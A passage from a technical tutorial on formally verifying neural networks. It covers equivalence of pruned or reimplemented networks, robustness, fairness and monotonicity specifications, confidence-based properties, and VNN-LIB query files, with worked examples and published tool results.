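|---|---|---|
| x₂ ≥ x₁ | 0.0152x₁ + 0.0772x₂ − 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.894 |
| x₂ ≤ x₁, second neuron on in both | 0.0143x₁ + 0.0781x₂ − 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.894 |
| x₂ ≤ x₁, second neuron on only in B | −0.0657x₁ + 0.9581x₂ − 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.184 |
| x₂ ≤ x₁, second neuron off in both | 0.0183x₁ + 0.0089x₂ − 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.161 |

The two networks are therefore equivalent on this square for ε = 0.9 but not for ε = 0.5, where (10, 10) is a counterexample. If the inputs only range from 0 to 1, a tolerance of 0.07 is enough. No tolerance is enough for all real inputs, because the difference at (t, t) is 0.0924t − 0.03 for positive t.

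The sum of two tolerances can be a loose bound. Network B is within 0.853 of the maximum on this square, and B′ is within 0.894 of B. B′ must therefore be within 1.747 of the maximum, but its largest error is only 0.9.

### Joining two networks into one

A verifier built for single networks can check equivalence if we place the two networks side by side, as in self-composition, and add a layer that subtracts one output from the other. The two networks are equivalent within ε when every output of the combined network lies between −ε and ε. Teuber and colleagues ran general verifiers on such combined networks, with specifications written in VNN-LIB, the standard file language. A later section covers VNN-LIB's support for several networks.

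This doesn't make the problem easier in theory. Earlier work had shown that proving equivalence within ε is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, and Teuber and colleagues showed that proving same-class equivalence is too.

In practice, most verifiers lose the information that both networks receive the same input. Suppose we compare Network A with an identical copy for inputs between 0 and 1. Interval bounds put each output between 0 and 2, so the outputs appear to differ by up to 2. Even the exact output range, 0 to 1, leaves a possible difference of 1, because it allows one copy to return 0 while the other returns 1.

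Linear bounds only partly solve the problem. For Network A they were x₂ from below and (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 from above. Subtracting the lower bound for one copy from the upper bound for the other gives (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, which is still 1 at (1, 0). Splitting the square along x₁ = x₂ would be enough to prove the copies equivalent here, but a large network may need an enormous number of splits.

In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) tried this test on ReluVal and DeepPoly, two existing verifiers for single networks. The task was to prove that a network equals itself to within a small tolerance. ReluVal ran out of time after several hours. DeepPoly doesn't split the problem into cases, so extra time could not help.

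### Carrying the difference through the layers

Paulsen and colleagues solved the problem with differential verification, which pairs each neuron in one network with the corresponding neuron in the other and bounds the difference between their values. All differences are zero at the input.

Suppose the two networks have the values h and h′ before an affine layer, with weights W and W′ and biases b and b′. The difference after the layer is

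(Wh + b) − (W′h′ + b′) = W(h − h′) + (W − W′)h′ + (b − b′).

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the other two add the difference from this layer's weights and biases. If the networks are identical, all three terms are zero in every layer, so a single pass proves that the outputs are equal.

ReLU never enlarges the difference between two values or reverses its sign. If the difference before ReLU is 0.3, it lies between 0 and 0.3 afterwards, even if we don't know whether either neuron is on.

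For Network B and its rounded copy on the square from 0 to 10, the calculation looks like this:

1. Before ReLU, the three hidden neurons differ by 0.03x₁, 0.03x₂ and 0.03x₁ − 0.03x₂. These differences lie in the ranges [0, 0.3], [0, 0.3] and [−0.3, 0.3], and they stay in those ranges after ReLU.
2. Multiplying them by B's output weights, 0.24, 0.84 and 0.97, and adding the results gives a range of [−0.291, 0.615].
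3. The output weights themselves differ by 0.04, 0.04 and −0.03. The hidden values of B′ are at most 5, 11 and 10, so this adds [−0.3, 0.64].
4. The output biases differ by −0.03.

One pass with plain ranges shows that the difference between the two networks lies between −0.621 and 1.225, which proves equivalence for ε = 1.3. Separate interval bounds for the two networks would give −19.83 to 20.725. The true range is −0.03 to 0.894, and a verifier that also keeps linear expressions can prove equivalence for ε = 0.9 with one split along x₁ = x₂.

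ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions and for recognising handwritten digits and human activities. No other tool in the comparison proved more than 413.

In *NeuroDiff*, Paulsen and Wang (2020) made the bounds tighter. When a neuron may be either on or off, ReluDiff often has to replace an expression for the difference with a fixed range of numbers. NeuroDiff encloses the difference between sloping planes instead, which preserves some of its dependence on the inputs. For some neurons, it also introduces a new variable that stands for the difference. If the same unknown difference reaches the output along two paths with opposite signs, it can then partly cancel. The effect is visible on a small network with two hidden layers, whose weights are rounded to whole numbers and whose two inputs range from −2 to 2:

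| Method | Bounds on the output difference |
|---|---|
| Separate linear bounds for each network | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff, sloping planes only | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| NeuroDiff, with new variables | −1.65 to 1.18 |

On a collection of 49 networks, NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff.

### VeryDiff

Teuber and colleagues built a newer tool, VeryDiff, that uses zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of vectors formed by starting at a centre and adding a fixed list of directions, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. VeryDiff computes one zonotope for each network's values and another for the difference between them. All three share the multipliers that represent the input, because both networks receive the same input. If the bounds are too loose, VeryDiff cuts the input region in half and repeats the computation on each half.

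They tested it on pairs made up of a network and a pruned version. The collision-avoidance networks had lost between 5% and 30% of their neurons, and the tolerance was 0.05. The digit classifier had lost 5%, and the tolerance was 1.0. Each tool had two minutes per task:

| Tool | Collision avoidance (306 tasks): proofs | Counterexamples | Digits (701 tasks): proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
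| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |

All tools ran on a single processor thread, which puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage because it is designed for graphics processors. A fairer test is to run VeryDiff without the zonotope for the difference, which reduced the number of digit tasks it proved from 352 to 23. α,β-CROWN remained better at finding counterexamples for the digit classifier, probably because it searches for them before it computes bounds.

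The method works best when the two networks have similar weights. In experiments with classifiers of rice grains, its advantage shrank as the weights grew further apart and as the number of hidden layers rose from two to four. The networks must have the same number of layers, so the method cannot compare a network with a distilled version of a different depth. Layer widths can differ, because rows of zeros can pad the narrower layer.

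Even an exact copy of a network can be hard to prove equivalent if its neurons are in a different order, because the verifier then compares neurons that don't correspond. Reordering them first, with a matching method like that of Benzing and colleagues, could solve this without changing the function the network computes.

### Agreement on confident inputs

Tracking the difference does not help with same-class equivalence. For two networks that classify digits and their pruned versions, VeryDiff proved equivalence in 885 of 1,199 tasks with the extra zonotope that tracks the difference, and in 895 without it.

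The 2ε rule explains why. Suppose the scores of two networks differ by at most 0.1. If we know only that the reference network puts "dog" first for an input, the lead of "dog" may be tiny, and the other network may put "cat" first. The bound guarantees that the other network also puts "dog" first only if the lead is more than 0.2.

Teuber and colleagues therefore proposed a specification that covers only inputs on which the reference network is confident, as measured by the probability that softmax assigns to the chosen class. Wherever this probability is at least a threshold δ, itself at least ½, the new network must choose the same class. This requirement is weaker than same-class equivalence on the whole region, but it can hold on a much larger region. Earlier work mostly proved agreement only in small neighbourhoods of selected images.

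Because of softmax, this condition isn't linear. But a class i with confidence of at least δ must lead every other class j by a fixed amount:

yᵢ − yⱼ ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

If the reference network gives class i a probability of at least δ, every other class j has a probability of at most 1 − δ. The ratio of the two probabilities is e^(yᵢ − yⱼ), so yᵢ exceeds yⱼ by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). For δ = 0.9, this lead is at least ln 9, or about 2.2. If a second network's scores before softmax differ from the reference's by at most 1, the lead can shrink by at most 2. By the 2ε rule, the two networks must therefore agree on every input where the reference is at least 90% confident.

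With two classes, the linear condition is equivalent to the original one. With more classes, it also admits some less confident inputs. For five classes and δ = 0.9, it can admit inputs with 69% confidence. A proof remains valid because it covers more inputs than necessary, but a counterexample may be one of the extra inputs, which the original condition excludes.

The main test used small networks that sort particle jets from collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider into five classes. Such networks might one day help decide which collisions to record, and they would have to be very small to keep up with the data. Teuber and colleagues pruned four networks by 10% to 50%, trained them a little further, and posed 1,600 tasks with different thresholds and input regions. VeryDiff found counterexamples for 1,427 tasks and proved equivalence for 77, while α,β-CROWN proved it for 18.

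Many of the counterexamples are unsurprising, because heavy pruning had reduced the accuracy of several networks from about 75% to between 33% and 56%. Lighter pruning removed 10% of one network's neurons and reduced its accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. VeryDiff proved in 300 seconds that this pruned network agreed with the original wherever the original was at least 90% confident. Without the zonotope for the difference, the tool had covered only 19% of the input region after ten minutes.

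Some of the other proofs establish very little. For three of the networks, both tools could prove agreement only on inputs where the reference network was at least 99.99999% confident.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) has since adapted the method to robustness, where one network receives two different inputs.

### Two implementations of the same network

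Exact equivalence is rarely a realistic goal after pruning, but it is a natural goal when the weights stay the same and only the program or the hardware changes. *EquivFusion* (2026) presents a tool that compares a design written in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, with the logic gates that implement it on a chip. In one example, the tool proved that the two were equivalent with 8-bit inputs and outputs, but found that they were not when the outputs had 32 bits. Narodytska and colleagues translate binarised networks, whose weights and hidden values are almost all 1 or −1, into logical formulas without approximation. A solver for such formulas can therefore decide whether two of these networks are exactly equivalent.

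The same question arises for large language models. Developers often publish a model for Hugging Face Transformers, a library of reference implementations, while companies run it with vLLM, a library optimised for speed. Both libraries use the same trained weights, but they may store matrices differently or combine several operations into one. A mistake in either library may produce wrong outputs without causing a crash.

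In *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, Zhan, Xia and Hu (2026) present Emerge, a tool that looks for such mistakes. It records each implementation as a graph of operations and puts both into an e-graph, a data structure that groups expressions known to be equal. It then works from the inputs towards the output:

1. It matches the inputs and weights of the two graphs. For example, it may discover that one library stores the transpose of a matrix in the other.
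2. If the same operation receives equal inputs in both graphs, it marks the results as equal.
3. It runs both implementations and looks for other intermediate results with nearly the same values. From these it guesses a general rule, such as that one library's "linear" operation equals the other's "addmm" with a transposed matrix.
4. It checks the rule before using it. If the operations are simple enough, a logical solver proves the rule. Otherwise, Emerge tests it on random inputs.

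The tool reports equivalence if these steps connect the two final outputs. It compares the structure of the computation rather than the range of possible values, so it doesn't need to determine which ReLUs are on or off and can handle far larger models than the verifiers above. It took 11 seconds for a version of GPT-2 with 70 million parameters and 350 seconds for a Mistral model with 12 billion.

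Emerge also detected 10 of 13 known bugs, while TTrace, a tool that compares intermediate values, detected 7. Emerge found 8 new problems that developers later confirmed. In one, vLLM lacked a scaling step that the model Qwen1 needs for long inputs.

Emerge's positive results are weaker than proofs. It used 86 rules across five full models. A solver proved 64 of them, and random tests supported the other 22. Those 22 include the rules for attention, a central part of every model Emerge checked. Emerge also examines only the operations that run on its chosen inputs, and two of the three bugs it missed were in branches that did not run on those inputs.

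### What the copy inherits

Equivalence lets an engineer reuse earlier proofs. If a verifier has proved that the reference network's score for some action stays below 1,499 on an input region, and a compressed network is equivalent to it within 0.05 on that region, then the compressed network's score stays below 1,499.05 there. If the two are exactly equivalent, every specification that holds for the reference network's outputs on that region also holds for the compressed network's.

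But a copy also reproduces the original's errors. The original particle-jet classifiers were right about 75% of the time, so a perfect copy would misclassify about a quarter of the jets. Under the confidence-based specification, the new network must repeat any error that the reference network makes with high confidence.

Comparing two implementations can miss an error that they share. Zhan and colleagues found that both Transformers and vLLM ignored a setting that controls attention scaling in GPT-2 when they used certain fast attention methods. Comparing only those two programs would not have revealed the omission.

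A strict equivalence requirement can forbid an improvement. Suppose an engineer wants to replace Network B with Network A and requires their outputs to differ by at most 0.5 for inputs between 0 and 10. The verifier will reject Network A, with (10, 0) as a counterexample, because Network A returns the correct answer, 10, and Network B returns 10.853.

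## Robustness, fairness and monotonicity

Equivalence compares two networks on the same input. Robustness, fairness and monotonicity instead compare one network's outputs on two inputs. All three have the same form: if N(x) = y, N(x′) = y′ and the inputs are related in a stated way, then the outputs must be related in a stated way. For inputs with m features, the conditions are:

- **Robustness:** if |x₁ − x₁′| + … + |xₘ − xₘ′| ≤ ε, then argmax(y) = argmax(y′). A car's classifier should not change its answer when a few pixels in a picture of a traffic sign change slightly.
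- **Fairness:** if xᵢ = xᵢ′ for every feature i that is not sensitive, then argmax(y) = argmax(y′). Two loan applicants who differ only in gender or ethnicity should receive the same decision.
- **Monotonicity in feature i:** if xᵢ ≤ xᵢ′ and all other features are equal, then y ≤ y′. A credit risk score should not fall when the number of missed payments rises.

Network A is monotone in both inputs, because raising either one never lowers the maximum. Network B is not monotone in x₂, because raising x₂ from 0 to 10 while x₁ stays at 10 lowers the output by 0.859, from 10.853 to 9.994.

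### Networks that generate the pairs

Self-composition reduces such a property to one about a single network, but the relations between inputs and outputs must still be in a form the verifier can handle. In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, Boetius and Leue express these relations as two small networks with hand-chosen weights. One generates related inputs from numbers that each lie in a fixed range. The other combines the inputs and outputs into a single number that is non-negative exactly when the required relation holds. Joining them to copies of the original network gives one large network, and the specification becomes that its output is never negative.

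To check that Network B is monotone in x₂, the generator could take x₁ and two candidate values s and t for x₂. It computes the smaller and larger of s and t with the same ReLU construction as Network A. The combined network then returns

B(x₁, max(s, t)) − B(x₁, min(s, t)).

For x₁ = 10, s = 0 and t = 10, this is −0.859, which refutes the specification.

Boetius and Leue's definition of monotonicity leaves out the condition that the other features are equal. Read literally, it requires the same output for any two inputs that share the value of feature i, so the output could depend only on that feature. Network A would fail this test, since it returns 5 at (0, 5) and 1 at (1, 0). The omission is easy to fix, but a verifier can't detect it because it only checks the network against the written specification.

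The formalism also covers fairness. The generator produces one copy of a person for each possible value of the sensitive feature, and the network must assign all copies the same class. Boetius and Leue left experiments to future work.

### Local and global robustness

A local robustness specification fixes x to one listed input, such as a test picture, and lets only x′ vary. The network's answer on x is known, so the specification is an ordinary property of a single run. Most published robustness results, including the certified accuracies in the first section, are local, so they give no guarantee for an input that is not close to a listed one.

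A global specification lets both inputs vary over a whole region. For a network that returns a quantity, the specification can limit how much the output changes. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, give the example of adaptive cruise control, where similar traffic situations should lead to similar control actions. Their definition requires the output to change by at most δ whenever no input value changes by more than ε.

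For Network B on the square from 0 to 10, ε = 0.1 gives δ = 0.203. The network is steepest where its second hidden neuron is off. Its output there is 0.07 + 1.0783x₁ − 0.9511x₂, so raising x₁ by 0.1 and lowering x₂ by 0.1 increases the output by 0.1 · (1.0783 + 0.9511), or about 0.203. For the same ε, Network A's output changes by at most 0.1.

To check this property in larger networks, Fukuda and colleagues bound the difference between the two runs at each neuron, much as differential verification does for two networks. If the bounds are too loose, their tool SABRE splits the problem by the sign of the difference at some neuron. On 817 problems, this worked better than splitting by whether a neuron is on or off in one run, though the method remains incomplete.

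### Why global robustness fails for classifiers

The obvious global specification requires a classifier to give the same class to any two inputs at most ε apart. No classifier that assigns more than one class within a connected region can satisfy it, however small ε is.

To prove this, let a and b be two inputs in the region with different classes. Because the region is connected, it contains a chain of inputs from a to b, each at most ε from the one before. The class must change at some step along the chain. The two inputs at that step are at most ε apart and have different classes, so they are a counterexample.

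The argument doesn't depend on any property of neural networks, so it applies even to a perfect classifier. It also applies to digital pictures, provided that ε allows one pixel to change by one brightness level, because a series of such changes can turn any picture into any other.

The argument doesn't apply to the fairness condition above, because that condition compares only applicants whose non-sensitive features are exactly equal. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* also gives a more general definition, in which those features may differ by up to ε. If the features vary continuously, this definition has the same problem as global robustness.

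### Requiring stability only for confident answers

One repair adds an extra class that means "not robust here" and ignores any pair in which either input receives it. Another ignores inputs with low confidence, where confidence is the probability that softmax assigns to the chosen class. Where two classes meet, their probabilities are equal, so neither can be above ½, and the specification therefore allows the class to change there.

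There are two versions of this specification, both for inputs x and x′ that are at most ε apart:

- **Asymmetric:** if the confidence at x is above κ, then x′ has the same class.
- **Symmetric:** if the confidence at both x and x′ is above κ, then they have the same class.

Athavale and colleagues introduced the symmetric version in 2026 because they found the original, asymmetric one too strict. In their example, a network classifies a picture as a dog with 95% confidence, and changing a few pixels changes the answer to "cat" with 60% confidence. With κ = 0.8, this violates the asymmetric property but not the symmetric one. The weaker requirement makes sense if the system rejects low-confidence answers or passes them to a person.

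They also illustrate the difference with a classifier that takes one number x and gives its two classes the scores x and 0. It chooses the first class with more than 75% confidence when x is above ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and the second when x is below −1.10. The asymmetric property for κ = 0.75 therefore holds up to a distance of about 1.10, and the symmetric property up to about 2.20. At a distance of 1.5, the inputs 1.1 and −0.4 violate only the asymmetric property.

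For a ReLU network on a bounded region and any κ above ½, both properties hold for some positive ε, because confidence can't fall from κ to ½ over an arbitrarily short distance. They are useful only if they hold for a large enough ε.

### Approximating softmax with a proved error

Most verifiers can't handle softmax exactly. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* replaces it in two steps. The probability of class i, with score zᵢ, equals σ(zᵢ − L), where σ is the sigmoid function and L is the logarithm of the sum of e^zⱼ over all other classes j. If M is the largest of the other scores and there are n classes, then

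M ≤ L ≤ M + ln(n − 1).

The probability therefore lies between σ(zᵢ − M − ln(n − 1)) and σ(zᵢ − M). The second step replaces the sigmoid with 35 straight segments that are never off by more than 0.005. The total error in the confidence is at most

(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 0.01.

This is 0.01 for two classes, 0.34 for five and 0.51 for ten. A proof for the approximated network carries over to the original if the verifier lowers the threshold by this amount. For κ = 0.9, the threshold becomes 0.89 with two classes and 0.56 with five. With ten classes it would be 0.39, which is too low, because the approximated network is guaranteed to choose the same class as the original only when its confidence is above ½.

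*Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Akshay and colleagues, 2025) avoids the sigmoid and uses only the chosen class's lead over the next-highest score, as does the confidence-based equivalence specification in the previous section. Proofs again remain valid, but with ten classes and a threshold of 80%, a reported counterexample may have a confidence of only 31%.

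### A grammar for confidence

Afzal and colleagues define a small grammar for conditions on a network's output. It allows linear inequalities, comparisons of a class's confidence with a constant, and any combination of these with "and" and "or". They use it for variants of local robustness, all of which concern small changes to a given picture:

- **Relaxed robustness** ignores wrong answers with low confidence. One network was 85.64% confident that a picture showed a horse, and an altered version became a deer with only 24.13% confidence. The network passes on this picture with a threshold of 80%, because every misclassified version within the permitted change has low confidence.
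- **Strong robustness** also requires the confidence to stay high. One ship remained a ship after the change, but the confidence fell from 96.17% to 22.21%.
- **Smoothness** limits how far the confidence may move in either direction.
- **Top-k robustness** requires the set of the k highest-scoring classes to stay the same. A handwritten 7 that becomes a 9 passes for k = 2 if 7 and 9 are the top two classes both times.

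Many verifiers work best with simple output conditions, so Afzal and colleagues turn each formula into extra layers at the end of the network. For example, several expressions are all at most 0 exactly when the sum of their ReLUs is at most 0. Formulas that mix "and" with "or" need a small margin, which can produce false counterexamples but not false proofs.

Tests of the method covered 8,870 tasks and networks of up to 138 million parameters. On handwritten digits, Marabou reached an answer more often with the extra layers than when it received the formula directly. α,β-CROWN, which had no interface for the original formulas, did even better.

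### Proofs over whole input regions

*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* tested the asymmetric property on four networks with at most 50 neurons each. Marabou proved that a credit-risk network was robust for confidence above 0.75 and found counterexamples below 0.7. It also proved that the network was fair with respect to gender and age at a confidence threshold of 0.5.

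Another network was trained on data from COMPAS, a program that US judges use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Marabou found violations for gender at every threshold. For ethnicity, it found a violation even at 0.99 and proved fairness at 0.999 after almost three hours. That proof may cover very few defendants, or none if the network never reaches that confidence.

Athavale and colleagues built a faster tool, TwoSafe, by extending VeryDiff, the equivalence checker from the previous section. Unlike VeryDiff, it has to represent pairs of inputs that may differ by up to ε, without losing the information that they are close. For an input between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, it writes the pair as

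x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b  and  x′ = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c,

where a, b and c each range from −1 to 1. This covers exactly the pairs that are at most 0.1 apart. The shared part, 0.45a, cancels in the difference, which is 0.05(b − c). With two independent inputs, the tool would have to start from a difference of up to 1.

The table gives the lowest confidence threshold for which TwoSafe completed a proof within two hours. The lowest threshold tried was 0.6.

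| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle jets | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Human activities | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Human activities | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

The strongest results are for the network that recognises human activities from wearable sensors. The proofs cover its entire input space with ε = 0.01, which is 1/200 of each sensor's range. TwoSafe completed most of the proofs in seconds. The developers had trained this network with a penalty on large weights, which tends to make verification easier.

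The results for collision avoidance are weaker than the word "global" suggests. On a scale from −1 to 1, three of the five inputs vary by 0.08 or less. Athavale and colleagues also found no input in this region on which the network reaches the required confidence. If none exists, the specification is true but guarantees nothing. They did find such inputs for the other networks.

### Choosing a distance

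Every robustness specification depends on how it measures the distance between two inputs. Bollig's formula uses the Manhattan distance, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all pixels. With a limit of 1 and brightness values from 0 to 1, one pixel may go from black to white, or ten pixels may change by 0.1 each. Such changes could come from a speck of dust on the lens. If the limit is instead 0.1 for each pixel, the whole picture may become slightly brighter, but no pixel may go from black to white.

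Both measures overstate the change when a picture shifts sideways by one pixel. The brightness changes by 1 at every sharp edge between black and white, so both distances are large, although a person would hardly notice the shift. A small distance can also include changes that matter. If a few bright pixels are the only sign of a tumour, a specification that lets those pixels change freely requires the network to give the same output whether or not the tumour is visible.

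*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* gives each feature its own tolerance for how much two inputs may differ. In tables of personal data, a single limit for all features would treat a year of age like a unit of income. The paper's definition of fairness requires non-sensitive categories, such as occupation, to match exactly.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), a standard whose second part (24029-2) covers formal methods, gives the example that a network that recognises a car should still do so when the picture is rotated by up to 5 degrees. According to the standard, local properties are more common because they are easier to specify. Global ones are practical where the inputs have a clear enough meaning for developers to say which values to expect in use, as in collision avoidance.

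The standard requires developers to specify the domain (the set of possible inputs) through clearly defined attributes. Anyone who wants to prove that a network still performs well with noisy inputs must state a stability property, which describes how far the output stays the same as the inputs vary. This property can set a threshold for the change in the output, or give the size of the largest region over which the output stays the same. The standard advises against stability properties for chaotic systems, where small changes in the input should have large effects. It does not prescribe a distance or a tolerance, so two developers can both follow this rule and prove very different things.

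### Monotonicity by proof or by design

Regulators require monotonicity in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support, according to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026). The paper shows that checking monotonicity for an arbitrary trained ReLU network is coNP-complete, as is checking robustness. It recommends avoiding this difficulty by either repairing violations during training or choosing an architecture that is always monotone.

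The simplest such architecture has no negative weights and uses an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives a short proof that raising this network's input never lowers its output. Suppose raising the input lowers no value in some layer. The weighted sum of those values can't fall, because the weights are non-negative. Adding a bias shifts the sums before and after the change equally, and the activation function preserves their order. So no value in the next layer falls, and the same argument applies to every layer up to the output.

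Developers can keep the weights non-negative by training unrestricted numbers and using their squares as the weights, as that paper does, or their absolute values, as in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026). If increasing a feature should lower the score, they can reverse the feature's sign first.

Monotone networks also make other specifications easier to check. When each input has a lower and an upper limit, the smallest output occurs when all inputs are at their lower limits, and the largest when all are at their upper limits. Two runs of the network therefore give the exact output range without case splits.

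But *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) points out that networks with non-negative weights and the usual convex activation functions, such as ReLU, can only represent convex functions. Suppose a risk score should rise from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, and then stay at 1 until the feature reaches 2. A convex function that is 0 at 0 and 1 at 2 can be at most 0.5 at 1, so such a network can't represent this score. Other activation functions can avoid this restriction. A network with some negative weights can also be monotone, as Network A shows.

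*Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) calls monotonicity "hard" when the architecture guarantees it and "soft" when training only encourages it. A network with soft monotonicity still needs a verifier if the property has to hold for every input.

Monotonicity can also be local. *veriFIRE* (2026) describes an industrial wildfire detector that should respond consistently as a fire becomes more intense. For each pair of a background picture b and a fire t, the developers add a layer that computes b + s · t, where the number s sets the fire's intensity. The verifier then searches a range of values for s instead of all possible pictures, but each proof covers only one background and one fire.

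### Fairness and proxies

The fairness formula forbids a network from using a sensitive feature directly, but allows it to use a postcode that reveals nearly the same information. Suppose 90% of group A and 10% of group B live in the north of a city, and a bank's network approves every applicant from the north and no one else. The network satisfies the formula because two applicants who differ only in their group always receive the same decision, even though it approves 90% of group A and 10% of group B.

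Boetius and Leue call this property dependency fairness and consider it "overly simplistic", because anyone can satisfy it by withholding the sensitive feature from the network. They still find it a suitable example for experiments with global specifications. It is also useful when a network receives the sensitive feature, because a counterexample then proves that changing this feature alone changes the network's decision about someone. The violations in the COMPAS network are of this kind.

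One way to handle proxies is to treat the postcode as sensitive too, which Bollig's formula allows. But income, occupation and education may also be related to group membership, and a network that has to ignore every such feature may have little left to base a decision on.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed another approach in 2012, which is to treat similar people similarly. The difference between two people's scores must be at most a constant times the distance between the people, where distance measures how different they are. Whoever defines the distance can decide that two applicants with the same income and payment history are close even if they live in different parts of the city. Once the distance is defined, the specification is precise, but its fairness depends entirely on that definition.

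A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. If group membership influences where people live, the comparison must also change the postcode. This accounts for proxies such as postcode directly, but someone must supply a model of what causes what. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* finds that checking counterfactual fairness is as hard as checking monotonicity, so the main obstacle is likely to be obtaining the causal model.

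Group fairness compares groups instead of individuals, for example by requiring equal approval rates. The bank's network fails this test because it approves 90% of one group and 10% of the other. Neural network logic can express the condition for a fixed list of applicants by counting approvals. Stating it for a whole population also requires knowing how common each kind of applicant is.

Equal rates can conflict with dependency fairness. If the only input to the bank's network is whether someone lives in the north or the south, it can equalise the rates only by approving everyone or no one. If the group is also an input, the network could approve group A in the north and group B in the south, which gives both groups a rate of 90%. But two people in the north who differ only in their group would then get different decisions.

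## Machine-readable specifications and the arithmetic they assume

A verifier usually takes two files, one containing the network and the other specifying the property to check, such as fairness or robustness.

The network file is normally in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a common format for passing trained networks between programs. It stores the weights and a graph of the network's operations. Network A's graph is a matrix multiplication, a ReLU and another matrix multiplication.

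The specification file is a query in VNN-LIB. In version 1.0 of that language, the query for the claim that Network A never exceeds 1 when its inputs lie between 0 and 1 looks like this:

```
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X0) (<= X0 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X1) (<= X1 1.0)))
(assert (> Y0 1.0))
```

Each operator comes before its arguments. By convention, input names start with X and output names start with Y. The last line is the negation of the claim.

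### What VNN-LIB 1.0 left open

Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, list four faults of the old version:

- It has no formal syntax, so developers of solvers have implemented incompatible variants.
- A query can mention only one network, with one input and one output. To compare two runs, users had to merge two copies into a single ONNX file. The file they verified was then not the file they deployed, and the solver could not share bounds between the copies.
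- It has no number types, so a query can't state whether the solver should reason about real numbers or about the rounded numbers of a computer.
- It has no defined meaning. Without one, nobody can prove that a solver answers queries correctly, or that a tool which writes queries writes the right ones.

Queries are also long. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an image classifier whose robustness specification is one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

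### A swap test in VNN-LIB 2.0

Version 2.0 keeps the style of the assertions but requires the user to declare every network first. This query tests whether swapping the inputs of Network B can change its output by more than 0.5:

```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)
(declare-network B
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network B_swapped
  (equal-to B)
  (declare-input U real [2])
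  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 10.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 10.0)))
(assert (== U[0] X[1]))
(assert (== U[1] X[0]))
(assert (> (- Y[0] V[0]) 0.5))
```

The first declaration introduces a network with two real inputs, X[0] and X[1], and one real output, Y[0]. Indices start at 0, so X[0] is x₁. The second declaration introduces another run of the same network, with its own names for inputs and outputs. The first two assertions restrict both inputs to values from 0 to 10, and the next two give the second run the same inputs in reverse order. The final assertion requires the first output to exceed the second by more than 0.5. The opposite difference doesn't need a separate check because the allowed inputs include both orders of every pair.

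The query contains no quantifiers. Roy and colleagues interpret it as the question of whether any inputs make all the assertions true at once. Invariance is a claim about all inputs, so the user has to ask for a violation. The right answer to this query is "satisfiable", because X = (10, 0) is a counterexample with a difference of 0.811. If we replace 0.5 with 0.9, the answer becomes "unsatisfiable", which proves invariance within 0.9.

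Mistakes in such a file can be hard to notice. If someone forgets the negation and writes `<=` in the last line, the solver can return "satisfiable" with the input (1, 1), which is not evidence for or against invariance. Swapping 0.0 and 10.0 in an input's bounds is worse, because no input then satisfies the assertions. A sound solver therefore returns "unsatisfiable", and the result looks like a proof.

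The statement `equal-to` requires both declarations to use the same model file. `isomorphic-to` is for networks with the same graph but different weights, such as Network B and its rounded copy. Their number types can also differ, which is useful when one network is a quantised version of the other. Both statements let a solver apply deductions about one network to the other.

A query can also use `declare-hidden` to name an intermediate result, for example to check whether Network B has an input at which its second hidden neuron is off and its error is above 0.5. Neural network logic can't express such a question, and the answer may differ between two networks that compute the same function.

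### Where the meaning comes from

A VNN-LIB query has a definite meaning only if the ONNX file has one, but ONNX does not formally define its operations. Cordeiro and colleagues quote the documentation for convolution, which says in one sentence that the operator takes an input and a filter and "computes the output". A working group has been working since 2024 to define part of ONNX precisely, but it had not announced a release date when Roy and colleagues wrote.

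VNN-LIB 2.0 relies on a "network theory", which specifies everything VNN-LIB needs from a model format: which number types exist and which set of numbers each one stands for, how to add, multiply and compare those numbers, and which mathematical function a given model file computes. The definition of VNN-LIB 2.0 then refers to "the function computed by this model", which the network theory defines. When a new version of ONNX adds a number type, only the theory has to change.

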